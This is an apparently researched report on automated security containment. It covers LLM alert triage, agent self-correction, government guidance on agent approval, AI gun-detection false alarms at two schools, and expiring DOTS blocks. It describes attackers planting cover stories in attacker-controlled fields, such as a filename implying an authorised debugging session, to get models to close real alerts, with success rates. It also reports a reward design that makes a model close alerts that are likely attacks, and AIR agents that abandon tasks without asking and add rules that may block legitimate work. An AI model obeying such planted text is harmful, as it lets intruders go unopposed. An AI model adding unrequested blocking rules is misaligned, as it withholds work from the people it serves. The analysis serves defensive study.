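Training can make a model more willing to close alerts. Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for sending one to review. It lost 1 point for closing a real attack and earned 0.5 for sending one to review. If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p points on average, and sending it to review earns 0.5p. Closing earns more whenever p is below 0.4, so a model that maximised its average reward would close an alert with a 39 per cent chance of being an attack.

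Before this step, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts about attack types missing from its training. Afterwards, the share rose to between 43 and 86 per cent across the six training runs. Canale treats the reward as only a possible explanation. Making the penalty for closing an alert about a real attack five times as large reduced the errors in one pair of runs and slightly increased them in another. Still, the calculation illustrates how a designer can unintentionally set a tolerance for missed attacks.

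Attackers can also trick the model into closing an alert. Enriquez's simulated intruder provoked Defender into acting, whereas Canale's adaptive attacker tried to prevent action by writing cover stories into fields that an intruder controls, such as a program's name. One file was named to suggest that an engineering team had authorised a debugging session for an urgent fix. The attacker saw only the verdict and could try again.

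Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 such attacks without a cover story. With cover stories, the attacker got it to close 22 per cent of the rest at the first attempt and 56 per cent within eight. Gemini 4 was harder to persuade. It closed four of 28 without a story and 17 per cent of the rest after one attempt, and the next three attempts brought no further successes. Most attempts backfired because the models called the case malicious. Under an automatic policy, a failed story could get the attacker isolated, which makes repeated attempts risky. An attacker with compromised machines to spare might accept that risk.

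### How many isolations were wrongful

About 21 of the 24 isolations under the 0.8 threshold hit a real threat, a precision of 87.5 per cent. This isn't comparable with the 99 per cent that Microsoft claims for Defender, because precision depends on how common attacks are. Canale's company suffers about 49 attacks a day among 200 people, far more than a real company would face.

If attacks were a hundred times rarer, or about one every two days, the software would make about 0.14 correct isolations a day. Wrongful isolations might stay at two a day, because they come from harmless activity that continues whether or not anyone is attacking. Only about one isolation in 15 would then hit a real threat.

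This example applies the decision rule from the beginning to the earlier figures for the laptop, with the 20 minutes between the two medians as the time saved. At a precision of 87.5 per cent, the rule justifies acting at once if a wrongful isolation lasts less than 3,500 minutes. At a precision of one in 15, the limit falls to about 36 minutes. The same software could therefore need an expiry of half an hour in a company that is rarely attacked, while two days would be short enough in a company under constant attack.

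Raising the confidence threshold would help only if the model were more likely to be right when its confidence was higher. Canale checked this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18. A model that always answered "50 per cent" would score 0.25, so the worse Gemini model's stated confidence was almost useless as a guide to its reliability. The small trained models stated a confidence of 0.9 every time. If one of them controlled containment, every "malicious" verdict would trigger isolation at the 0.8 threshold and none would at 0.95.

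One type of wrongful action in the simulation was isolating an engineer who was handling an incident, which could prolong an outage for everyone. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and little damage is possible. Other proposals add that the action must be reversible.

### Response times measured in seconds

A median of 8.9 minutes is slow for software that isolates at once, but detection probably accounts for most of that time. In the same simulated run, the detectors and flash-lite together took a median of almost six minutes to detect an attack, although the model took only about a second per alert.

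*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) measured how long AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, take to respond once something has gone wrong. The agents were all built on OpenAI's GPT-5, and the harm came from their own actions rather than from an intruder. After each step, an agent checks rules written in ordinary language. If it has just copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, for example, it deletes the copy and abandons its task without asking anyone. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

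Agents that write code took 6.9 seconds to recognise an incident and 10.5 seconds to contain and repair it. Agents that operate a web browser took 11.7 and 25.9 seconds. Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing these times with how long companies take to contain a breach, because the agents' times cover a single step of one agent's work. An agent also has direct information about what it has just done, whereas a security system has to infer what an intruder is doing.

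Despite this speed, the checks slowed harmless tasks, from 65 to 91 seconds in a browser and from 27 to 40 seconds in a simulated household. An experiment like Canale's would not measure this loss of availability, because it affects everyone a little at a time and involves no wrongful action.

The agents raised no false alarms in 50 harmless household tasks or 35 harmless browser tasks. With only 50 household trials, the true false-alarm rate there could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The browser test is weaker evidence because the agents completed only eight of the 35 tasks, for reasons unrelated to the checks.

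A fast response also can't undo every kind of harm. Xiao and colleagues tested the code-writing agents on 25 categories of risky behaviour and marked repair as inapplicable in 18 of them because the damage was irreversible. For example, once an agent has posted a confidential file online, deleting its own copy achieves little. In those 18 categories, the main benefit was the new rule, which prevents the harm from happening again. But the rule stays in force after the incident, so a badly written one could keep blocking legitimate work until somebody removed it.

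### Scoring the damage done by a response

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) scored the harm that a response itself causes. They first asked 230 people with programming skills to compare written plans for recovering from an agent's mistake. Participants rated each plan from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including speed and "side harms" such as downtime, disruption or legal risk, and then chose the plan they would want if the harm had happened to them.

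Across 1,130 pairs of plans, people preferred fast and tightly focused ones. Side harms had no statistically significant effect on their choices, but the data are consistent with people caring about side harms as much as about speed. The estimated effect of avoiding side harms was 0.09, with a margin of error from about −0.10 to 0.28, and the estimate for speed was 0.26. The participants agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict, and none of them had actually lost a connection or a file.

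Li and colleagues then built a test called BackBench, with 50 tasks on a virtual computer where an agent has already done harm. In one task, the agent has posted confidential employee information in a public chat channel. People watched videos of pairs of attempts and chose the better one. A language model, GPT-4.1, also judged written summaries of the attempts, giving separate scores for how quickly the agent contained the harm and for its "collateral impact".

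The collateral score runs from 1, for severe unnecessary damage, to 5, for no damage to anything valuable. Deleting harmless files or disabling the network without restoring it lowers the score. An isolation that nobody ends could therefore score well on speed but badly on collateral impact. The judge's instructions give the collateral score more weight where continuity is critical, as with a live database or a medical device.

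The published results are overall preferences between systems, so they don't show how much collateral damage was traded for how much speed. A score from 1 to 5 also can't distinguish an hour offline from a day. The cyber-range cost function described earlier can, but applying it to Canale's 24 isolations would require the duration of each one, which the simulator's results don't include.

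## Government guidance and proposals on acting without approval

Canale concluded that automatic action suits cases where confidence is high and little damage is possible. Someone still has to decide which actions qualify and who may authorise them. Government cybersecurity agencies published two documents in 2026 that are relevant to these decisions. In the first, six agencies recommend human approval before an AI agent takes any high-impact action. The trade press reported the second as a call for faster containment. The two documents mostly concern different agents, so they are less contradictory than they sound.

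### The May guidance and the November alert

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from Australia's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document mainly covers AI agents that an organisation runs for its own purposes, such as approving purchases or installing updates. In one scenario, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

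The agencies recommend that a person approve high-impact actions beforehand, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, where errors have serious consequences. They say the organisation, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, after classifying them by impact, likelihood and reversibility. When the stakes are moderate, they accept approval by several AI agents instead of a person. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

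The second document, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), is a 30 November alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also co-wrote the May guidance. It covers attackers' use of toolkits in which language models automate stages of an intrusion. CISA reports numerous incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It says the frameworks target the same weaknesses as earlier attacks, but faster and in more organisations. Most of its advice is therefore preventive, such as exposing fewer machines to the internet and installing security updates promptly.

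Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, presents CISA's alert as a call for speed and "advance authorization". The description of advance authorization is accurate, since CISA tells organisations to designate authorised users to perform "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. Speed is presumably the purpose, but CISA sets no time limit for containment and doesn't mention automatic containment.

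| | May guidance | November alert |
|---|---|---|
| Agents concerned | Mainly the organisation's own | Attackers' |
| Automatic containment | Automatic limits on an agent that behaves unexpectedly | No recommendation |
| Delegated authority | Human approval of high-impact actions; expiry timers when agents delegate tasks | Designated users carry out preapproved, tested actions |
| Notice | Logs, alerts and escalation to human reviewers | No recommendation |
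| Expiry of a containment measure | No recommendation | No recommendation |

The May guidance includes expiry only for permissions. The agencies want an agent's credentials to lapse when its job is complete. A laptop that an agent had isolated could therefore stay offline indefinitely after the agent's authority to isolate computers expired.

Neither document recommends notifying users whose computer or account stops working, though CISA lists separate guidance for service providers on communicating under pressure as a further resource. In the incident Enriquez described, even security analysts mistook Defender's restrictions for an attack, so notifying these users probably deserves its own recommendation.

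### Where the two documents overlap

Both sets of advice apply when a company lets a language-model agent contain intruders. Isolating the shared server from the earlier example is plainly a high-impact action, so under the May guidance a person must approve it before the agent acts. Taken literally, "prior human approval" could include permission that the head of security gave months earlier. But the agencies also recommend approval checkpoints within the agent's workflow, which suggests that they mean approval of each action.

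CISA clearly accepts approval in advance, but it assigns the action itself to "authorized users", apparently meaning people. A company that followed both documents strictly would approve server isolation beforehand and have a person carry it out. This would prevent an argument at 3 a.m. about whether isolation is allowed, but the engineer's half-hour delay would remain.

The conflict may not arise for an ordinary laptop, because the agencies let each organisation decide what counts as high impact. Some products may also fall outside the May guidance, which focuses on agents built on large language models. Defender combines several kinds of model, most of which are not language models, but an employee who loses her connection is affected the same way whichever kind is used.

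The agencies' advice on uncertainty is harder to apply to security software. They recommend that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person whenever a situation is uncertain, which they call a fail-safe default. This works for an agent that pays invoices, since an invoice can usually wait, but if a security agent stops during an attack, the intruder can continue.

The FBI combines both kinds of advice in Countershift, a 90-day campaign that it launched on the same day as CISA's alert. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* reports that the bureau tells organisations to decide who can act in an emergency, but also to require human approval for important decisions by AI tools. *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026) describes the first task as deciding who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services. The FBI therefore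 seems to want a person to make the decision during the incident, with authority that the organisation settled beforehand.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to become the best defence against these frameworks eventually, but says AI defence programmes need time to mature. For now, it puts basic precautions first. Some of these, such as limits on how many requests an account can make or challenges that block automated visitors, already restrict people automatically. They don't need approval each time because a legitimate user usually loses only a few seconds. This suggests a graded response, in which software slows a suspicious account at once and a person decides whether to suspend it.

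The Centre also recommends honeytokens, decoys placed where no legitimate user would go, to give early warning and waste an attacker's time. They could also support automatic containment, since contact with a decoy is better evidence of an intrusion than a language model's stated confidence, which Canale found unreliable. But an employee's backup software might touch a decoy by accident, so this evidence also needs testing.

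### The case for wider autonomy

Much of the public argument for letting software act alone comes from security vendors. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Roy Katmor, chief executive of the vendor Orchid Security, argues that companies can't counter autonomous attacks simply by hiring more people. He says attackers have the advantage if they operate at machine speed while defenders manage access at human speed. He wants the US government to fund defensive automation and set practical standards for automated containment.

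John Harmon of Elastic, another vendor, makes a similar case in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. He cites his company's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. An engineer who took half an hour to respond would be far too late. Harmon would automate much of the response, but keep a "human in the lead" for critical decisions and record every decision the AI makes.

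These companies have a commercial interest in automation, but the problem they describe is real. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth of the vendor Nextron Systems, who says an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. Roth recommends giving attackers less to reach by withdrawing services and removing unnecessary software, accounts and connections to suppliers. An organisation that does this has fewer emergencies, so it needs less emergency power.

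Some of the delay also comes from collecting data rather than waiting for approval. Harmon says that two-thirds of security operations centres lose a full day each week assembling data from disconnected tools. Software could do that work without authority to isolate a computer, and the engineer would then spend less of her half hour collecting evidence.

The argument for autonomy is strongest where no engineer is on call. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, also a vendor, points out that a rural hospital or water utility may have nobody watching alerts overnight. He proposes government funding for shared round-the-clock monitoring, which would supply a human to watch them. Until such a service exists, a small hospital without overnight staff has to either allow automatic containment or leave an intruder unopposed until morning.

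### Approving a class of actions in advance

*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, by the computer scientist Mohamed Chahine Ghanem, proposes reconciling speed with human control by having an accountable person define in advance which reversible actions the machine may take alone. Ghanem calls this range an "action envelope". Any action outside the envelope needs approval, and if it can't wait for approval, the machine must not take it.

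The last rule covers actions that are too dangerous to authorise in advance but too urgent to review, a case the official documents don't address. Ghanem in effect accepts that the attack may then continue until a person arrives.

Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how much autonomy to allow for an action. Consequence is how much harm a mistaken action would do, and reversibility is whether and how quickly people can undo it. Time-criticality is whether the decision is due before a competent person could review it. Verifiability is whether something independent of the acting model can check its judgement. Adversarial exposure is how much an attacker can influence the evidence. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important because mistakes do less lasting harm when people can undo them.

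| Action | Most autonomy allowed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rank alerts | Full autonomy | The software changes nothing on the network |
| Block an address or slow a session | Bounded autonomy | Automatic expiry, rate limits and later audit |
| Isolate a production computer | Bounded autonomy | Tested automatic restoration; otherwise a person approves each case |
| Change the envelope or disable a control | None | People always decide |

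Under this proposal, a company couldn't leave Defender on its default settings, because someone at the company would have to set the envelope and answer for the results. Ghanem also wants that person to be independent of the team that builds or operates the models. A team that has spent a year tuning a detector may trust it too readily.

Ghanem's criteria can conflict when applied to intrusion detection. Isolating a laptop is reversible and urgent, which qualifies it for bounded autonomy. But if the detector's verdict has no independent check and an attacker can influence its evidence, another of his rules limits the machine to advising. He doesn't say which rule takes priority. This conflict will be common because intruders produce much of the evidence a detector uses, as Enriquez's staged attack and Canale's cover stories showed. A company could avoid it by requiring a second, independent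 signal before isolation, such as contact with a decoy.

The framework is a proposal, and Ghanem reports no experiment. He predicts that when there are many actions to review, auditing a sample of bounded automatic actions will catch more errors than asking people to approve each one. He would count the prediction as refuted if, as their workload rose, reviewers who approve each action kept catching the same share of errors. Canale's simulation can't settle whether the prediction is right, because its simulated reviewers never get tired.

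### A six-second approval

In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) built a system that keeps a person in charge of every change to the network. It starts an investigation when one computer makes more than 25 sign-ins within ten seconds. A neural network summarises the recent sign-ins around that computer, and a model trained by reinforcement learning chooses each next step from a list of five. Four of these look up evidence, for example in firewall records, and the fifth ends the investigation with a verdict. The model can't give a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources.

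One language model then explains the recommendation to an analyst, and a second checks whether the evidence supports it. The system can't isolate a computer or disable an account until a person clicks to approve. It can therefore only look things up on its own, which is much less than Ghanem's envelope allows.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested the system on 58 days of recorded activity from a real network, including staged attacks. Precision was 91 per cent, and the system found 87 per cent of the labelled attack events. These figures give some evidence of how well the system recognises attacks. They don't measure the harm from isolating the wrong machine, because in a recording attackers can't respond to containment and no employee loses a connection. In an analysis of readiness for companies, the researchers also discuss guarantees that actions can be reversed, but these aren't among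 their four measured results.

The fourth measured result is that a full cycle, from detection to human approval, took a median of 6.3 seconds. The alert alone can take up to 2.5 seconds, which would leave less than four seconds of a median cycle for the investigation, the written explanation and the click. No one can weigh the evidence for isolating a server in that time. Either the approver was waiting at the screen and clicked almost immediately, or the approval was part of a scripted test, so the result does not refute the claim that human approval is too slow.

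The figure shows that the software adds little delay when a person is ready to respond. But Vallabhaneni and colleagues assume that their models will sometimes be wrong, and they rely on the human approver as the last check. To limit automation bias, Ghanem requires approvers to form their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, whereas SENTINEL-RL shows the analyst the recommendation together with an argument for it. A slower approval might therefore protect the company better, although in a fast attack the delay would also allow more damage.

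### What restoring a connection can't undo

Ghanem's envelope depends on actions being reversible, but some losses remain after the isolation ends, as the accountant's lost night did. Suppose software wrongly isolates a hospital ward computer for 20 minutes while a nurse is ordering medicine from the pharmacy. If the order waits in a queue, it arrives 20 minutes late. If the ordering program drops it and the nurse believes it went through, the patient may not get the medicine at all. A shop that loses its connection for 20 minutes can also permanently lose a customer.

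The earlier decision rule missed this kind of harm because it charged only for each minute of isolation. Let K be the loss that a wrongful isolation causes immediately and that restoration can't recover. Acting at once then pays if

p·a·D > (1−p)·(K + c·T).

For the laptop in the earlier example, with p = 0.9, losing a sale worth $100,000 would cut the longest tolerable wrongful isolation from 6,750 minutes to 1,750. If the sale were worth more than $135,000, acting at once would be the worse choice however short the expiry.

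Many losses of this kind begin only at a deadline. If the medicine has to be ordered within 15 minutes, an isolation that expires after 10 does little harm, but one that lasts 20 could be serious. An organisation setting an expiry therefore needs to know the deadlines of the people who use the machine. Notice can also reduce the loss, because a nurse who learns at once that her computer is offline can phone the pharmacy.

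Ghanem partly allows for this. He limits the envelope to actions that people can reverse on a timescale the organisation can tolerate, and he treats consequence as a separate criterion. But his rule for assigning bounded autonomy requires only that an action be urgent and either reversible or verifiable. Isolating the ward's computer could pass that rule even though it fails his definition of bounded autonomy, which mentions bounded consequences. The definition seems a better guide than the rule.

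Actions that can each be reversed alone may also be irreversible together. An administrator can easily re-enable one disabled account, but not when the administrator's own account is disabled too, as in Enriquez's test. An envelope therefore has to limit the combined effect of the actions as well as each action.

Automatic restoration also conflicts with the FBI's advice to verify that systems are safe before restoring them. An attack is less likely to resume when a block on an outside address expires than when a computer's isolation does, because an attacker who regains access to the network's edge still has to break in. Ghanem specifies automatic expiry for blocks and tested automatic restoration for isolated computers, but doesn't say whether a timer or a person should start that restoration. Starting it only after a check would follow the FBI's advice, but wrongly isolated computers would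 stay isolated longer when nobody is available to check.

Waiting can do irreversible harm too, because nobody can take back stolen data. Asking only whether isolation is reversible therefore biases the decision towards waiting. Most office laptops are good candidates for pre-authorised action, because a short isolation probably does less permanent harm than an hour of data theft.

Systems that control physical equipment are poor candidates for acting without approval. Ghanem excludes them from his framework because their actions often can't be reversed. Harry Thomas of the security vendor Frenos told Zurier that whoever receives an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility may have to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Advance authority would help only if the utility had already identified which connections it can safely cut. Thomas suggests that government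 help utilities reach regional responders who understand industrial systems, and train and keep staff who know how their plants run. Those people could list the connections that are safe to cut and test the list before an emergency.

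## School lockdowns and police calls set off by AI weapon detection

Ghanem excludes physical systems from his framework, but some American schools already use AI to set off a physical emergency response. Software scans the schools' camera feeds for guns, and an alert can start a lockdown or bring armed police within minutes. Two false alarms in late 2025, at Kenwood High School in Maryland and Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida, tested the human checks meant to prevent mistakes.

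### From camera to police

Kenwood belongs to Baltimore County Public Schools, which uses software from Omnilert, a security company in Virginia. The software searches footage from ordinary surveillance cameras for objects that look like firearms and estimates how likely each is to be a threat. Omnilert's monitoring staff review any alert above a set threshold before they pass it to the school's security personnel (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

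Omnilert claims in a press release that its staff can verify a detection in as little as three seconds. The system can then call the police, lock doors and sound alarms within another two seconds. Baltimore County chose a slower arrangement with a second human check. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's own safety staff validate or cancel each alert, and notify the police only of alerts they validate.

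| Step in Baltimore County | Who can stop the process |
|---|---|
| Software flags an object | Nobody; the software drops objects below the threshold |
| Omnilert's staff check the image | Omnilert's staff |
| District safety staff check the alert | District safety staff |
| Police respond | Police |

On paper, this process requires two approvals before anyone acts. But principals and some police officers receive the alert at the same time as the district's reviewers, which the district says is "for awareness purposes". They therefore learn of a possible gun before anyone has decided whether to act on it.

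### The cancellation at Kenwood

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged the object in his hand as a possible gun, and the company's staff forwarded the image at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two district safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled the alert.

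At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. Four students sued in November 2026. In their complaint, as described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, they allege that officers handcuffed all four. No court has ruled on it yet.

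The system sent the principal a cancellation, but she apparently didn't notice it in time. According to the Baltimore Banner's report on an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education, she had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation text. The principal said she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and heard from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

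The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* that the principal overrode the cancellation, which would mean she knew about it. The district says she did not know, and the inspector general's account is consistent with this, though it relies partly on her own statement. Either way, the district's procedure gave her no authority to validate an alert.

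### Why cancelling is harder than raising the alarm

A cancellation needs more reliable delivery than the alarm it cancels, because everyone who might act on the alarm has to read the cancellation, while an alarm works if one person who can respond reads it. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. If each of them independently had a 5 per cent chance of overlooking any given message, the chance that all 15 would overlook the alarm would be practically zero, but the chance that at least one would overlook the cancellation would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. Most people who miss a cancellation will do no harm, because they will leave the alert to the safety staff.

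The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees them in the same format. A shorter list would reduce the risk, but principals taken off it could learn of a real gunman two minutes later. It would probably be better to keep them on the list and, after a cancellation, have the link in the original message open a large "cancelled" notice with the video behind it.

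According to the complaint, the principal sent a screenshot of the alert to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. The automatic cancellation went only to the alert's original recipients and couldn't update the screenshot. The district could make each alert expire after a few minutes and require anyone who wants to act on it after that to call the safety office first. The Kenwood alert was 13 minutes old when the principal reported it, so a one-minute call would have revealed the cancellation. For an alert that hasn't expired, the police could make the same call while officers are on the way.

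WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also identified as a weakness that the district loses control over the alert notifications once the police are involved. Even if the principal had noticed the cancellation at 7:20, she might have had no reliable way to stop the officers. Ten police recipients had also received the alert, and Engel asks why none of them told the officers on their way to the school. As with the analysts who mistook Defender's restrictions for an intrusion, the people who acted lacked information that others already had.

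Most of the harm at Kenwood occurred when officers drew their guns, so ending the search sooner would have helped little. In the earlier decision rule, this harm is part of K, the loss that no expiry can reduce. A correction would have been useful only if it had reached the officers before they reached the students.

### A clarinet held like a rifle

Seminole County Public Schools in Florida uses a similar system from another company, ZeroEyes. WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025) explains that when the software spots a potential gun, it sends images to ZeroEyes headquarters, where a person checks whether the weapon is real. On 9 December 2025, the system flagged a figure in a hallway at Lawton Chiles Middle School. Reason's *Brickbat* (2025) reports that human reviewers confirmed the potential threat and alerted the police.

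The police report describes someone in camouflage and a tactical vest, holding an object "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) recounts that an officer searched classrooms but couldn't find the person. Dispatchers then told him that a closer review of the image suggested the rifle might be a band instrument. He went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found a boy with a clarinet who was in costume for a Christmas dress-up day. The officer questioned him, and the police took no further action.

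The principal told families that the lockdown was brief, and 99.1 WQIK's *Oviedo Middle School Code Red Triggered After Clarinet Mistaken For Weapon* (2025) says that it continued until the authorities confirmed there was no threat. Neither gives a length in minutes. The lockdown lasted at least until the officer reached the band room, since the students there were still hiding. The principal wrote that the student's pose "triggered the Code Red to activate", which leaves unclear whether the software locked the school down by itself or a person did so after the reviewers' alert.

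A time limit on a school lockdown could require whoever is in charge to decide every ten minutes, say, whether to renew it. That would prevent children from hiding for an hour because nobody remembered to give the all-clear. A fixed expiry would be a poor way to end the lockdown, because the doors might open while a gunman was still inside.

The officer at Lawton Chiles received the correction before he found the student, but the cancellation at Kenwood didn't reach the officers in time. This probably helps explain why the Lawton Chiles student faced only a few questions while the Kenwood student was handcuffed, although the incidents differed in other ways, including the students' ages and the number of officers.

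The message to families mentioned an instrument held like a weapon but left out the camouflage and the vest. One parent, Kylee Ciullo, told WKMG that, as a result, other parents were joking that a tuba would shut the school next. She thought the system had done its job and the district should have said why. The message also asked families to warn their children about pretending to have a weapon, though the boy had told police he was unaware of how he was holding the clarinet. An incomplete notice can mislead people about both the software and the person it flagged.

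### What a human check adds

Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, told the Post that the image strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad". If so, a second reviewer at headquarters would probably have agreed with the first, because both would have seen the same misleading picture. Someone at the school could have told them it was dress-up day. A human check is most valuable when the reviewer has information that the software lacks, for the same reason that a second, independent signal improves an intrusion detector.

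Kenwood complicates this conclusion, because the district's staff cancelled an alert that Omnilert's staff had approved, apparently after looking at the same footage. The complaint says they recognised a bag of crisps. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the two groups had different tasks. Omnilert considers a missed gun the worst possible failure, so it designed the system to have people check every object that might be one. The district's staff had to decide whether to call the police. Yet the principal also watched the video and enlarged the image, and she still reported it. A second look can therefore correct a mistake, but whether it does depends on who looks and what that person has to decide.

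Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that the human check is biased. He told the Post that when software flags a gun and seconds may be critical, the reviewer will err on the side of calling it a weapon. The figures from Baltimore County only partly support him. Matthews reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software initially flagged, so its reviewers don't approve everything. But fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. At these rates, out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

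### The companies' defence

ZeroEyes denies that it made a mistake at Lawton Chiles. "That was better to dispatch [police] than not dispatch," Alaimo said, adding that school and police officials want an alert if there is even "a fraction of a doubt". The lockdown was still a wrongful action because there was no threat, but a reasonable decision can lead to one. If a fast response to a real gunman prevents 100 times as much harm as a false alarm causes, responding is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real gun exceeds about 1 per cent.

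That calculation depends on which response the alert sets off. Asking a nearby staff member to check another camera does almost no harm, so it could be justified even when the alert is very unlikely to be right. Sending officers who expect a gunman risks killing a student. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warns that false reports also cause alarm fatigue. Alaimo's argument supports responding to weak evidence, but it doesn't show that every response should be armed.

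Omnilert's position has shifted. In October 2025, it told CBS News (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*) that its involvement ended when the system marked the event as resolved, and that the system had "operated as designed". The district's superintendent also said that the program had done what it was supposed to do. After the lawsuit, the company apologised to the students and told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The later statement describes the problem better, because a system designed to send alerts should also be designed to send the messages that withdraw them.

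The district still supports the system, according to *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (TMZ, 2026). According to the complaint, officials introduced it with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). This seems overstated, since the district had a procedure for validating and cancelling alerts, and its safety staff followed it within two minutes. The complaint is better supported on training. The district told the inspector general that it had trained principals in person before activating the system, but it supplied no attendance logs to prove it. It has since retrained administrators and police partners and agreed to adopt the inspector general's recommendations.

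### How often the systems are right

WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit also claims more than 99 per cent of alerts in Baltimore County schools were false positives. The claim is based on the inspector general's finding that under 1 per cent of alerts required a call to the police. Matthews points out that some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software's precision in recognising guns could be higher than 1 per cent. The published figures don't show how much higher, or how many police calls ended with officers finding a weapon.

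The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which analyses moving objects and doesn't use a person's race. Allen's grandfather disputes the finding and asks whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white. Software can make more mistakes with some groups than others even if it has no data on which group a person belongs to. Comparing false alarms by race, adjusted for how often each group appears on camera, would be a better test of the software, but it wouldn't answer the grandfather's question about the principal.

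Evidence of true detections comes mostly from people with a stake in the systems. ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but that total doesn't measure false alarms or prevented attacks. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions one district where an AI system identified six real firearms. David Riedman, who founded a database of school shootings, calls the technologies unproven, though ZeroEyes briefly employed him before dismissing him in 2023.

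The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes a two-year official study of ways to detect deadly weapons in public middle and high schools and report them quickly to the police. The study's published reports will omit details about individual schools and school systems, so they may not show Baltimore County's error rate.

The software can miss a real attacker even when a school accepts many false alarms. Omnilert's system was in use at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a 17-year-old shot and killed another student. The system missed his handgun, reportedly because he was too far from the cameras. A student injured in the attack has sued Omnilert, alleging that it failed to disclose such limits. A lower alert threshold would not have helped if the gun was barely visible in the footage, and it would have sent reviewers more images of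 harmless objects.

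## Internet protocols whose blocks expire by themselves

The false alarm at Kenwood could end safely only if the people who received it also read the cancellation. Two internet mechanisms, neither of which uses AI, can end a block without anyone sending a message. In DOTS (Distributed Denial-of-Service Open Threat Signaling), one network filters traffic at another's request and stops after a set time unless the other network repeats the request. In route flap damping, an older mechanism, a router ignores an unreliable route until it has been stable for long enough. Damping blocked so many healthy routes that many operators switched it off.

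### A request that lasts an hour

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many hijacked computers flood a victim with traffic until its connection or machines are overloaded. The victim can't filter out a flood that has already filled its incoming line, so it needs help from an upstream network, such as its internet provider. *Distributed Denial-of-Service Open Threat Signaling (DOTS) Signal Channel Specification* (Boucadair, Shallow and Reddy.K, 2021) defines how the victim's software (the client) requests that help from the provider's server.

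The client lists the addresses under attack and must state how long the request should last. Boucadair and colleagues recommend 3,600 seconds (one hour) because renewing a request that often is not usually a burden, and the request still expires promptly if the client quits unexpectedly. They cite no measurements for this figure, so it is a judgement.

To renew the request, the client sends it again before the hour is over. It may ask for a different lifetime, but the server must reject the renewal if anything else has changed. A client that wants to extend the filtering from two machines to a whole network therefore has to make a new request.

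A client can also ask for an unlimited lifetime, which the server may refuse. The server must always tell the client what lifetime it has granted. While the filter is active, the server periodically sends status messages, which must include the remaining time and can include the amount of traffic dropped. These messages go only to the network that asked for help, so if the filter mistakenly drops a legitimate visitor's traffic, the visitor gets no explanation from DOTS.

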